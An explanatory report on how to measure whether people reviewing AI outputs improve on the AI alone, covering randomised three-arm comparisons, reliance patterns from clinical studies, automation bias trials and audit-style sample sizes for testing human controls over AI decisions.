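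A higher average with AI does not prove that any individual did better than both the AI and themselves alone. Suppose the AI scores 50, half the players score 40 alone, and the other half score 60. With the AI, the weaker players copy it and score 50, while the stronger ones ignore it and still score 60. The average with AI is 55, which is higher than both the AI's score and the players' solo average of 50, even though no player beat both the AI and their own solo score.

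Baek and colleagues calculated the minimum share of people who did better with the model than either they or the AI would have done alone. They could not observe this directly, because no one played the same game both with and without the model. Instead, for each player without the model, they took the higher of the player's score and the AI's. If 70 percent of these figures are 50 or less, but only 30 percent of players with the model score 50 or less, then at least 40 percent of people must have gained. The minimum was between 30 and 60 percent for the three products in the game. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one product. It was slightly negative for another, though that negative result could be chance.

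Players also saw actual demand and their running profit as they played, which is more feedback than participants got in most earlier experiments. The experiment did not test whether this feedback was why they did well.

Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a version of GPT-4 customised to work with doctors on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, doctors in the trial did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors and the AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the best language model alone outscored novices using language models on most tests, though the novices did better on one set of very hard questions.

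Combining a person's answers with an AI's may not improve results, even if the two make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules that chose between a person's answer and an AI's. On one dataset of 717 items, the best rule scored 53.4 percent, the same as the stronger AI alone. A perfect rule, which would always pick the right one to believe when the two disagreed and either was correct, would have scored 70.4 percent.

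### Testing the AI alone without putting it in charge

An employer may be unwilling or legally unable to let an AI make real decisions just for the third arm. It can instead run the AI in the background on every case and record the output without acting on it. This works if someone can find out the correct answer whatever the decision was, as when an expert panel can determine what a scan showed.

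This comparison is harder when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A bank can see whether a borrower repays, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a method for such cases and applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county uses a risk score to recommend either releasing the arrested person without payment or requiring cash bail. In each of 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the recommendation.

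Because the choice was random, the two groups of cases were comparable, and the researchers could estimate how the recommendation changed the judge's error rate. They could also calculate what the score would have recommended in every case. If the judge released someone without payment, the researchers could tell from later records whether that was a mistake. If the judge set bail, they couldn't know what would have happened without it, so they calculated a range for the AI-alone arm, from the best possible result to the worst. The method assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision.

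Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail requirements more often than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. The researchers present these results as an illustration because they used interim data. Still, the trial shows that a court can compare the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the score alone while a judge makes every decision.

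### Running the comparison at work

MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Vaccaro's view that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and suggests randomised experiments as a remedy. The simplest method is to assign each incoming case at random to a person with or without the AI, while the AI also runs in the background on every case. Experts then judge whether each decision was right, without knowing which arm produced it.

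When a study randomly assigns cases to be handled with or without AI, someone who uses the AI on some cases may learn from it or get out of practice, which changes how they handle the others. Assigning each person or team to work either with or without the AI reduces this problem but requires more people or teams.

If every team will eventually get the AI, the employer can introduce it to one team at a time, in random order. Each month, the employer compares the teams that have the AI with those still waiting. With a simple before-and-after comparison, it could credit the AI with an improvement that came from a quiet season or a new manager. It should report the early weeks separately from the later ones, since people may be learning when to rely on the AI.

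Measures of quality should include what happens after the decision. If an AI helps officials write letters in half the time, but more claimants call back because the letters confused them, the office has moved some of the work instead of saving it. In software, faster coding can leave more for colleagues to review. Time per case also matters. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. A clinic would have to decide whether the improvement justified seeing fewer patients.

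Evaluations should report results for rare, difficult cases separately, because an average can hide them. Suppose a benefits office tests 1,000 claims, 100 of them difficult. An error on an ordinary claim costs $20 to correct, while one on a difficult claim costs $1,000 in appeals, back payments and hardship to the claimant.

| Arm | Errors on 900 ordinary claims | Errors on 100 difficult claims | Overall accuracy | Cost of errors |
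|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 54 | 20 | 92.6% | $21,080 |
| AI alone | 9 | 40 | 95.1% | $40,180 |
| People with AI | 36 | 15 | 94.9% | $15,720 |

The AI alone is the most accurate, but its errors do more than twice as much harm as those of people with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend measures that weight errors by the harm they do. In the bail trial, the choice between the judge and the score also depended on how errors were weighted. For missed court dates, the analysis favoured the judge if an unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without payment.

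A fourth arrangement is possible if the office can recognise difficult claims in advance. It could leave the ordinary claims to the AI and give the difficult ones to people with AI. Based on the table, that would produce 24 errors, an accuracy of 97.6 percent and a cost of $15,180, before counting the staff time it saves. The office would have to test this arrangement too, because officials who see only difficult claims may handle them differently.

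With only 100 difficult claims, the gap between 15 and 20 errors could easily be due to chance. The office can collect a larger number of difficult claims by having its experts check all of them but only a sample of the ordinary ones. To calculate overall accuracy, it must then weight the two groups by how common they are in its normal work.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy is only a relative measure. A team that gets 45 percent of cases right has synergy if the person alone gets 35 percent and the AI alone gets 40, but it may still be unfit for use. The office should therefore set a minimum standard before the test and check it separately for groups such as disabled claimants, because an overall gain can hide poor results for them. Ferrario and colleagues add that little is known about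 whether synergy lasts when the AI changes or people learn. A significant software update is a good reason to repeat the comparison.

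## Do reviewers follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

A three-arm comparison can show that people with AI do worse than the AI alone, but not why. They may have followed its bad advice or rejected its good advice. An employer who guesses the cause could make things worse, for example by warning staff against a system they already trust too little. To find the cause, the employer needs to know what each person thought before seeing the AI's output.

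### Eight reliance patterns

The reviewer first records a judgement, then sees the AI's output, and then records a final decision. Evaluators later compare all three with the adjudicated answer. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations, which researchers call reliance patterns.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies that followed this procedure. The table gives the paper's counts for two of them. In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with advice from a real AI tool.

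| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | What the person did | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI shared | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a right answer that the AI shared | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
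| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected an error that the AI shared | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept an error that the AI shared | 82 | 1,126 |

The four patterns in which the person and the AI disagree give two rates:

acceptance of right advice = accepted right advice ÷ (accepted + rejected right advice)

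resistance to wrong advice = resisted wrong advice ÷ (resisted + followed wrong advice)

Ideally, reviewers' acceptance rate for right advice and resistance rate for wrong advice would both be 100 percent. Low acceptance indicates under-reliance, and low resistance indicates automation bias. The radiologists resisted wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases (91 percent) but accepted right advice in only 46 of 284 (16 percent). The endoscopists followed the AI more often, resisting wrong advice in 954 of 1,494 cases (64 percent) and accepting right advice in 827 of 1,078 (77 percent).

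The radiologists scored 76 percent alone and 77 percent with the AI, below the 80 percent the AI scored alone. Only the endoscopists achieved synergy, scoring 80 percent with the AI, compared with 77 percent on their own and 73 percent for the AI alone.

### What synergy requires

Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The final decision can then differ from the AI's output only when the person overrules it. Each time the person is right to do so, the team gains one case over the AI alone, and each time the person is wrong, it loses one. The same reasoning applies to the comparison with the person alone, which gives two equations:

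team − AI alone = (resisted wrong advice − rejected right advice) ÷ all cases

team − person alone = (accepted right advice − followed wrong advice) ÷ all cases

Campagner and colleagues prove that, under the assumption about agreement, there is synergy if and only if both differences are positive. This means that people must be right more often than the AI when they overrule it, and the AI must be right more often than they had been when they give way to it.

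The radiologists met only one of the conditions. They gave way to the AI in 67 disagreements, and it was right in 46 of them, so the advice helped them a little. But they overruled it in 440 disagreements and were right in only 202, less than half. The endoscopists gave way to their AI in 1,367 disagreements, and it was right in 827. They overruled it in 1,205 and were right in 954.

People sometimes change their answer even when the AI gave the same one. To account for this, we add the number of shared errors they corrected to both brackets and subtract the number of shared right answers they abandoned. The knee team then scores 3.0 percentage points below the AI, since (202 − 238 + 1 − 11) ÷ 1,548 = −0.030. The colorectal team beat the endoscopists alone by 3.4 points and the AI alone by 7.3.

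Synergy can still leave a lot of avoidable error. In the colorectal study, at least one of the endoscopist's first judgement and the AI was right in 87 percent of cases, 7 points more than the team achieved. In the knee study, the gap was 17 points. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) recommends reporting this gap as well as the gain over each party alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that a team that always picks one of the two answers cannot do better than picking the better one in every case. To exceed that limit, the team has to produce answers that neither party gave.

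### The "dominance trap"

Four of the seven studies showed no synergy, and in all four the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting its errors.

The published counts do not support that explanation. In the four studies, clinicians rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

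| Study without synergy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 238 of 284 (84%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 102 of 173 (59%) | 12 of 83 (14%) |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 649 of 1,025 (63%) | 75 of 485 (15%) |
| Inflammation in small-bowel videos | 350 of 534 (66%) | 61 of 397 (15%) |

If the clinicians had never followed wrong advice, the team would still have scored below the AI in the first three studies. It would have scored higher only in the small-bowel study, by 40 of 4,480 readings. By contrast, the radiologists in the knee study would have scored above the AI if they had accepted right advice in 93 of the 284 cases instead of 46.

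A stronger AI makes synergy harder, and this can happen even when reviewers stay just as vigilant. As the AI improves, it is right in a larger share of disagreements, so a person who nearly always sticks to a first judgement rejects correct advice more often.

This distinction affects which remedy to choose. Campagner and colleagues suggest, among other things, slowing people down by making them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The clinicians in all seven studies had already done that. Committing first may even have made them more reluctant to change their minds, and so caused some of the under-reliance. The studies had no comparison group that saw the AI's judgement first, so we can't tell from them whether it did.

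Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, including all four without synergy. Clinicians may respond differently to a product they know from daily work. Both studies with a real AI showed synergy, but their clinicians were also slightly more accurate than the AI, so the use of a real AI may not explain the synergy. The counts also need some caution, because those for the knee study add up to 1,548 readings, while 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would produce 1,440.

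### Why an override rate says little

Many organisations already record how often staff overrule the AI (the override rate) or go along with it (the agreement rate). Both rates are easy to collect because nobody has to determine the correct answer, but they don't show whether the staff were right.

Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. One reviewer overrules exactly those 50, while another instead overrules 50 outputs that were right. Both have an override rate of 5 percent, but the first ends up with 100 percent accuracy and the second with 90. In the clinical studies, the radiologists overruled the AI in 29 percent of all readings and the endoscopists in 15 percent. More than half of the radiologists' overrides were wrong, so their higher rate was not a sign of more careful review.

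Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. A fall from 8 percent to 3 may mean that the AI improved or that the reviewers stopped reading. A sample of adjudicated cases from before and after the change can distinguish the two. A survey is a poor substitute because, as Lee points out, people's stated trust in an AI is often a poor predictor of how much they rely on it.

The rate of harm from following the AI can mislead if it is calculated over all cases rather than those where the AI was wrong. In a trial of AI assistance for pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong AI output, or 0.2 percent of 5,264 assisted readings. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so harm occurred in 10 percent of the readings where it was possible. With a less accurate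 AI, the 0.2 percent would rise even if reviewers caught the same share of its errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) has a similar problem. Pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches turned a right answer into a wrong one. The paper divides those 38 by all 560 assessments, which puts automation bias at about 7 percent. The resistance rate would be calculated only from the smaller number of cases in which the expert was right and the AI wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7 percent figure, although the resulting errors appeared to be larger.

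### Experiments with language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons or references, which might make wrong advice harder to reject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could revise their answers.

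The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but they did not outperform the model on its own. They accepted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64 percent) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65 percent). They changed their minds much more readily than the radiologists in the knee study, which led to more harmful switches. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, because the experiment had no group that reconsidered without the model.

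Expert quiz players showed a different weakness, often keeping a wrong answer when an AI agreed with it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded each team's answer before showing it the answers of two AI agents built on language models. The teams' first answers were right 43 percent of the time and their final answers 82 percent, slightly above the share of questions that anyone, human or AI, had initially answered correctly. Teams missed only 3.9 percent of their chances to adopt a right answer from an AI, partly because in about half of the cases they had no first answer or little confidence in it. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5 percent of the time. An employer who adds a second AI as a safeguard should therefore check what happens when it agrees with a mistaken reviewer.

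At least two randomised trials have tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

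The paper attributes the difference to automation bias, but the trial cannot establish how much of it that bias caused. Physicians given flawed advice on three of the six cases also lacked correct advice on those cases. A physician who scores 85 percent with correct advice and 60 percent alone would average 72.5 percent over the six cases if she ignored all the wrong advice. That is about what the second group scored, and it involves no automation bias. Separating the two effects would require a third group with no AI.

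The same problem affects an often-cited study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. Accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 percent when it was wrong among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Automation bias is hard to doubt here, because the inexperienced radiologists got only one mammogram in five right when the suggestion was wrong, so they were probably misled, not just left without help. But the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A deployed product might have a very different error rate.

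Most of the randomised evidence on language models also comes from written cases rather than live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A physician with a patient in the room has less time to check the advice, but may notice things that a written case leaves out.

### Explanations and forced reflection

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons might help them tell good advice from bad, but the results depend on the kind of explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examined several formats with 101 US radiologists, who each reviewed 20 real patient cases. According to a summary of the results in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely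 to follow wrong advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and according to *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

References can mislead as well. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to rate whether each cited passage supported the model's answer before they could revise their own, a form of forced reflection. The table shows how the ratings related to what the physicians did next.

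| Physician's view of the citations | Accepted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Reading the evidence therefore did not reliably protect the physicians from the model's errors. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof when it isn't. However, the result rests on only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Some may have already been convinced by the answer and so rated the passages as supporting it. An experiment that randomly varied the quality of the citations could test whether the passages themselves persuaded the physicians.

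Telling reviewers how reliable the AI is may help more than giving them reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians trained in AI received six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged across three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

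This is the best evidence here that a change to the display can help, but the benefit could be only about one point. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them worked. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. The source of the rating probably matters too. The quiz teams saw the AI agents' confidence scores for their own answers, and were right only 52 percent of the time when they relied on those scores to decide.

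### When staff see the AI's answer first

In many workplaces, reviewers see the AI's answer as soon as they open a case, so they record no initial judgement without it. Without that judgement for comparison, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who agreed with a wrong output was misled or would have made the same mistake alone.

An employer can still compare how often reviewers agree with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. If the two rates are nearly the same, the reviewers are not separating good outputs from bad ones. A wide gap is encouraging but does not establish synergy. The radiologists' final decisions matched the AI's in 80 percent of the cases it got right and 34 percent of the cases it got wrong. The endoscopists had a narrower gap (95 and 58 percent), but they beat their AI and the radiologists did not.

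Hiding the AI's output on a random subset of cases, while still recording it, is more informative. The bail trial in Wisconsin used this design, and the lung pathology trial did something similar by randomly assigning the order in which pathologists worked with and without AI.

Suppose a benefits office hides the AI's output from its officials on a random half of 2,000 claims, and independent experts later decide the correct outcome of every claim. The AI is wrong on 100 claims in each half. The table shows how many claims the officials decided correctly.

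| Claims in each half | AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (100) | 70 | 45 |
| AI right (900) | 720 | 837 |
| All (1,000) | 790 | 882 |

Showing the AI's output raises overall accuracy from 79.0 to 88.2 percent, but the AI alone would have scored 90 percent. When the AI is wrong, showing its output lowers the officials' accuracy by 25 percentage points. This comparison separates the effect of wrong advice from the loss of correct help, which the trials that compared right advice with wrong advice did not do.

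The office still cannot see the reliance pattern for any single claim, but it can calculate limits. If h is the share decided correctly with the output hidden, and s the share decided correctly with it shown, then among claims where the AI is wrong:

h − s ≤ share that the AI turned from right to wrong ≤ the smaller of h and 1 − s

With h at 70 percent and s at 45, the AI misled officials on between 25 and 55 percent of these claims. The share can exceed 25 percent because a wrong output may also prompt some officials to correct their own mistakes, which would offset some of the errors the AI caused. Officials would have been right on 70 percent alone, so their resistance to wrong advice was between 21 and 64 percent. Chance variation in 100 claims would widen that range further.

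Hiding the output could harm claimants if officials do worse without it, so the office can reveal it once the official has recorded a judgement and let the official revise before the decision takes effect. The office can then measure all eight reliance patterns on those claims, though the patterns may not hold for officials who see the AI's output before judging. Because the order was assigned at random, the office can also compare the accuracy of the final decisions and the time they took, and adopt whichever order works better. Doctors in the trial of a customised GPT-4 benefited from both orders, so published results offer little guidance on which to choose.

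## How many cases must be checked to show that a human control works?

Hiding the AI's output on random cases shows how that output influences the officials who normally see it. Before a benefits office counts those officials as a safeguard, it also needs to know how often their review fails in ordinary work. The office can rarely recheck every decision, so it has to work out what it can conclude from a sample. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company claims that a manager approves every payment, and much of their method applies to human review of AI.

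### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on auditing internal controls, *AS 2201*, distinguishes the design of a control from its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect significant errors when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. The control operates effectively if it works as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

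A benefits office might require an official to approve every AI recommendation to stop a payment. The design is faulty if the screen shows the recommendation but not the claimant's file, because even a careful official could not spot a wrong recommendation. If officials can open the whole file but approve 50 cases at a time without opening any, the design may be sound but the control is not operating.

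Auditors often test a control's design with a walkthrough, following a single transaction from start to finish using the same documents and software as the staff. One case is usually enough to reveal a design flaw, such as a screen that lacks the file the approver needs. Testing whether the control works in practice usually takes a sample of approvals, because the way staff carry it out can vary from day to day and from person to person.

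| Question | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone do the review? | The system's log | The payment stopped before anyone opened the case |
| Was the reviewer authorised? | The log and the list of authorised staff | A temporary worker used a colleague's account |
| Did the reviewer have enough time and information? | Opening times and a copy of what the screen showed | The official spent four seconds on a 20-page file |
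| Was the decision right? | An expert works through the case again | The official approved a wrong recommendation |

The PCAOB ranks the usual kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. It warns that asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. For a human check on an AI system, an auditor can answer the first two questions and part of the third by inspecting the log, but can answer the last only by repeating the work.

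The office should count the four kinds of failure separately, because they don't always occur together. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, notes that a payment made without the required approval may still be proper. An authorised official can also spend ten minutes on a case and still get it wrong.

Under COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a body funded by five accounting and auditing associations, a company is relying on AI if an AI system matches accounting entries to invoices and a manager approves the matches using only the system's output. The company is not relying on the AI if the manager repeats the matching on some or all of the items. An auditor who sees only the manager's signature cannot tell whether the manager repeated any of the matching.

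### Sample sizes

Suppose a share p of all reviews fail, by whatever definition of failure the office has chosen. A randomly chosen review is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen reviews are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants a sample so large that it would rarely be clean if the failure rate were p or higher. Setting the probability of a clean sample at 5 percent and solving for n gives:

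n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 percent confidence that a control fails less than 5 percent of the time, the office needs to check 59 cases and find no failures. For a limit of 1 percent, it needs 299 cases with no failures. The 95 percent confidence means that a control with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the limit, written as a decimal, gives nearly the same number of cases and is easier to remember.

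The size of the caseload hardly affects how many cases must be checked. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year and one that makes 10 million both need to check about 59 cases for the 5 percent threshold. An office can check noticeably fewer only when the sample is a substantial share of all its cases.

If some reviews in the sample fail, the sample's failure rate is the best estimate of the true rate, but the true rate could be much higher. Two failures in 200 cases is a rate of 1 percent. If the true rate were 3 percent, about 6 percent of such samples would still contain two or fewer failures. The office can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3.1 percent.

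The PCAOB uses similar figures to illustrate a tolerable failure rate of 5 percent. An auditor who finds no failures in 60 cases may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 percent is acceptably low, but may conclude that this risk is too high after finding two or more. Two failures in 60 is only 3.3 percent, but if the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would still contain two or fewer failures about 42 percent of the time.

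### How US federal auditors sample approvals

GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, sets out a complete procedure for testing a control in the financial audit manual it publishes with the federal inspectors general. The auditor first defines a failure, such as an invoice that no authorised person has approved and initialled. They then define the full set of cases and the period, check that the list of cases is complete, and draw a random sample.

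The table compares GAO's sample sizes, which are for 90 percent confidence, with sizes for 95 percent confidence calculated from the same kind of probability. GAO uses the lower level because its auditors generally have other evidence about the control, such as interviews and walkthroughs.

| Failures found in the sample | Rate below 5%, 90% confidence (GAO) | Rate below 5%, 95% confidence | Rate below 1%, 95% confidence |
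|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 78 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 158 | 181 | 913 |

An auditor who expects no failures checks 45 cases. If none fails, the result supports relying on the control. If one fails, an auditor who had rated the risk as low may raise it to moderate. If two or more fail, the auditor should conclude that the control is not operating effectively. The auditor should investigate the cause of any failure, which may be a change of key staff, a seasonal rush or human error.

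The auditor generally should not respond to a bad result by checking more cases, unless the plan allowed for this from the start, because doing so gives a weak control extra chances to pass. A control that fails 5 percent of the time has a 4.8 percent chance of passing a test of 59 cases. If the auditor ignores a failed test and draws another 59 cases, the control's overall chance of passing rises to 9.5 percent.

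GAO also asks auditors to decide whether several sites share one control. If the sites work differently, each needs its own sample. The same applies to reviewers. Suppose ten officials handle equal numbers of cases, nine never fail, and the tenth fails on 30 percent of his. The overall failure rate is 3 percent, so the office could correctly conclude that the rate is below 5 percent without discovering the tenth official's failures. To judge each official, the office would need 59 cases from each, or 590 in all.

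This procedure is harder to apply to AI-assisted decisions than to invoices. Anyone can see whether initials are missing from an invoice, but recognising a wrong benefit decision takes skill, and the person checking the sample can miss it. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that it would remain even if the auditor examined every item. If the office's checkers recognise only 80 percent of failures, p in the formula becomes 0.8 × p, and the office must check 74 cases instead of 59.

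### Why a clean sample may say little about the reviewers

These sample sizes work for failures that can happen with any case, such as approving it without opening the file, but they work badly for the most important failure, approving a wrong output, because that can happen only when the AI has made an error.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80 of the errors and also reject 20 sound outputs, so they pass 9,900 outputs, 20 of them wrong. The office then randomly samples 300 of the passed outputs, and experts check them all correctly. On average, the sample contains 0.6 errors. The table shows what would happen if the reviewers were worse.

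| Errors that reviewers catch, out of 100 | Errors left in passed outputs | Average number in a sample of 300 | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0 | 5% |

A sample of 300 with no errors establishes that fewer than 1 percent of the passed outputs are wrong. But as many as 96 of the 9,900 passed outputs could still be wrong, and the reviewers would then have caught 80 of 176 errors, or 45 percent. The sample may be clean mainly because the AI rarely makes mistakes. GAO likewise warns auditors that finding no errors in the accounts is not evidence that the controls over them are effective.

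To measure the hit rate, the office has to count errors instead of outputs. Reviewers must catch every error in a sample of at least 59 real errors to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 percent. If one output in 100 contains an error, experts would have to check about 5,900 outputs to find 59 errors. Avoiding that search is the main reason for planting known errors in reviewers' work.

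The office also has to draw the sample from the right cases. PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who looks for missing entries by sampling the recorded ones, which cannot work. The office can find errors that reviewers missed by sampling passed outputs, and false alarms by sampling rejected ones. Neither sample includes claims that the AI closed without sending them to an official, so those need a separate sample.

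### Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

Errors usually cluster in certain kinds of cases. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts, and the AI was highly accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. If faxes were rare, reviewers who checked the same share of each would mostly be checking clean PDFs, which needed it least.

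Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples some groups more heavily. Suppose the benefits office can identify 900 of the 9,900 passed outputs as high-risk, because the claimant's income is irregular or the documents are poor scans. These 900 outputs contain 15 of the 20 missed errors, and the other 9,000 contain 5. If the office checks 200 high-risk outputs and 100 others, it will find 3.4 errors on average, compared with 0.6 in a simple random sample of the same size.

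As in the three-arm comparison, the office must then reweight the results. PCAOB tells auditors to project the errors in each group separately and add the projections:

estimated errors in a group = errors found × cases in the group ÷ cases sampled from the group

If the experts find three errors in the high-risk sample and none in the other, the estimated total is 13.5 errors (3 × 900 ÷ 200, plus zero from the other sample). Without reweighting, the estimate would be 99 errors among the 9,900 outputs (3 × 9,900 ÷ 300), about seven times as many.

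The estimate for the low-risk group is still very uncertain. Even if a sample of 100 cases contains no errors, there could be more than 260 among the 9,000, and a single error in the sample would add 90 to the estimated total. Stratified sampling is a good way to find errors that the office can learn from, but a small sample cannot prove that the low-risk group is safe.

For some cases, even a small chance of missing an error is unacceptable. The PCAOB advises auditors to examine such items individually and keep them out of the sample. A benefits office might recheck every decision that would leave a family with no income, and sample only the rest.

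### Independent second reviews

Someone has to decide whether each sampled decision was right. The PCAOB lets auditors use other people's work only if those people are both competent and objective, and high competence cannot make up for low objectivity. On that principle, an official should not audit her own decisions, and a manager should not audit a team's decisions if his bonus depends on how many cases the team closes.

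The second reviewer should also work blind, from the original file without the AI's output or the first official's decision. If she sees them, she may make the same mistake for the same reason. In the colorectal study, endoscopists sometimes gave up a right answer they had already recorded. Blinding takes time, because the second reviewer has to redo the whole case and someone may have to remove notes that reveal the first decision. An office that can't do this for the whole sample could do it for the high-risk group.

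When the two reviewers disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose both decide yes-or-no cases correctly 95 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5 percent of cases, but the first reviewer will be wrong in only half of those. If the office treated every disagreement as the first reviewer's failure, it would estimate his error rate at nearly twice the true figure.

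A third expert or a panel therefore needs to decide the disputed cases, without knowing which reviewer gave which answer or whether the AI agreed with either. The expert or panel should also check a random sample of the cases where the reviewers agreed, since both could be wrong. If the reviewers' errors were unrelated, this would happen in fewer than one case in 300, but the rate could be much higher if both learned the job from the same mistaken guideline.

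Some cases will remain unsettled. The office should not drop a case because its records are missing, since missing records may be a sign of a careless review. PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily count a selected item as a failure if they cannot test it. The office can report cases separately if they have complete records but two defensible answers.

### AI graders

A language model can also act as the second reviewer. This AI grader could read all 9,900 passed outputs in the example, which are too many for an expert panel to read. COSO lists comparing outputs across independent AI models as one of its control methods, and suggests that AI can make some checks practical at a scale that would otherwise be impossible.

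How much a grader adds to an official's review depends on whether they miss the same errors. If each misses 20 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, only 4 percent of errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20 percent will get past both, and the grader adds nothing. Real cases are likely to fall in between. Gan and Gan cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of a human and an automated monitor that share some of their evidence.

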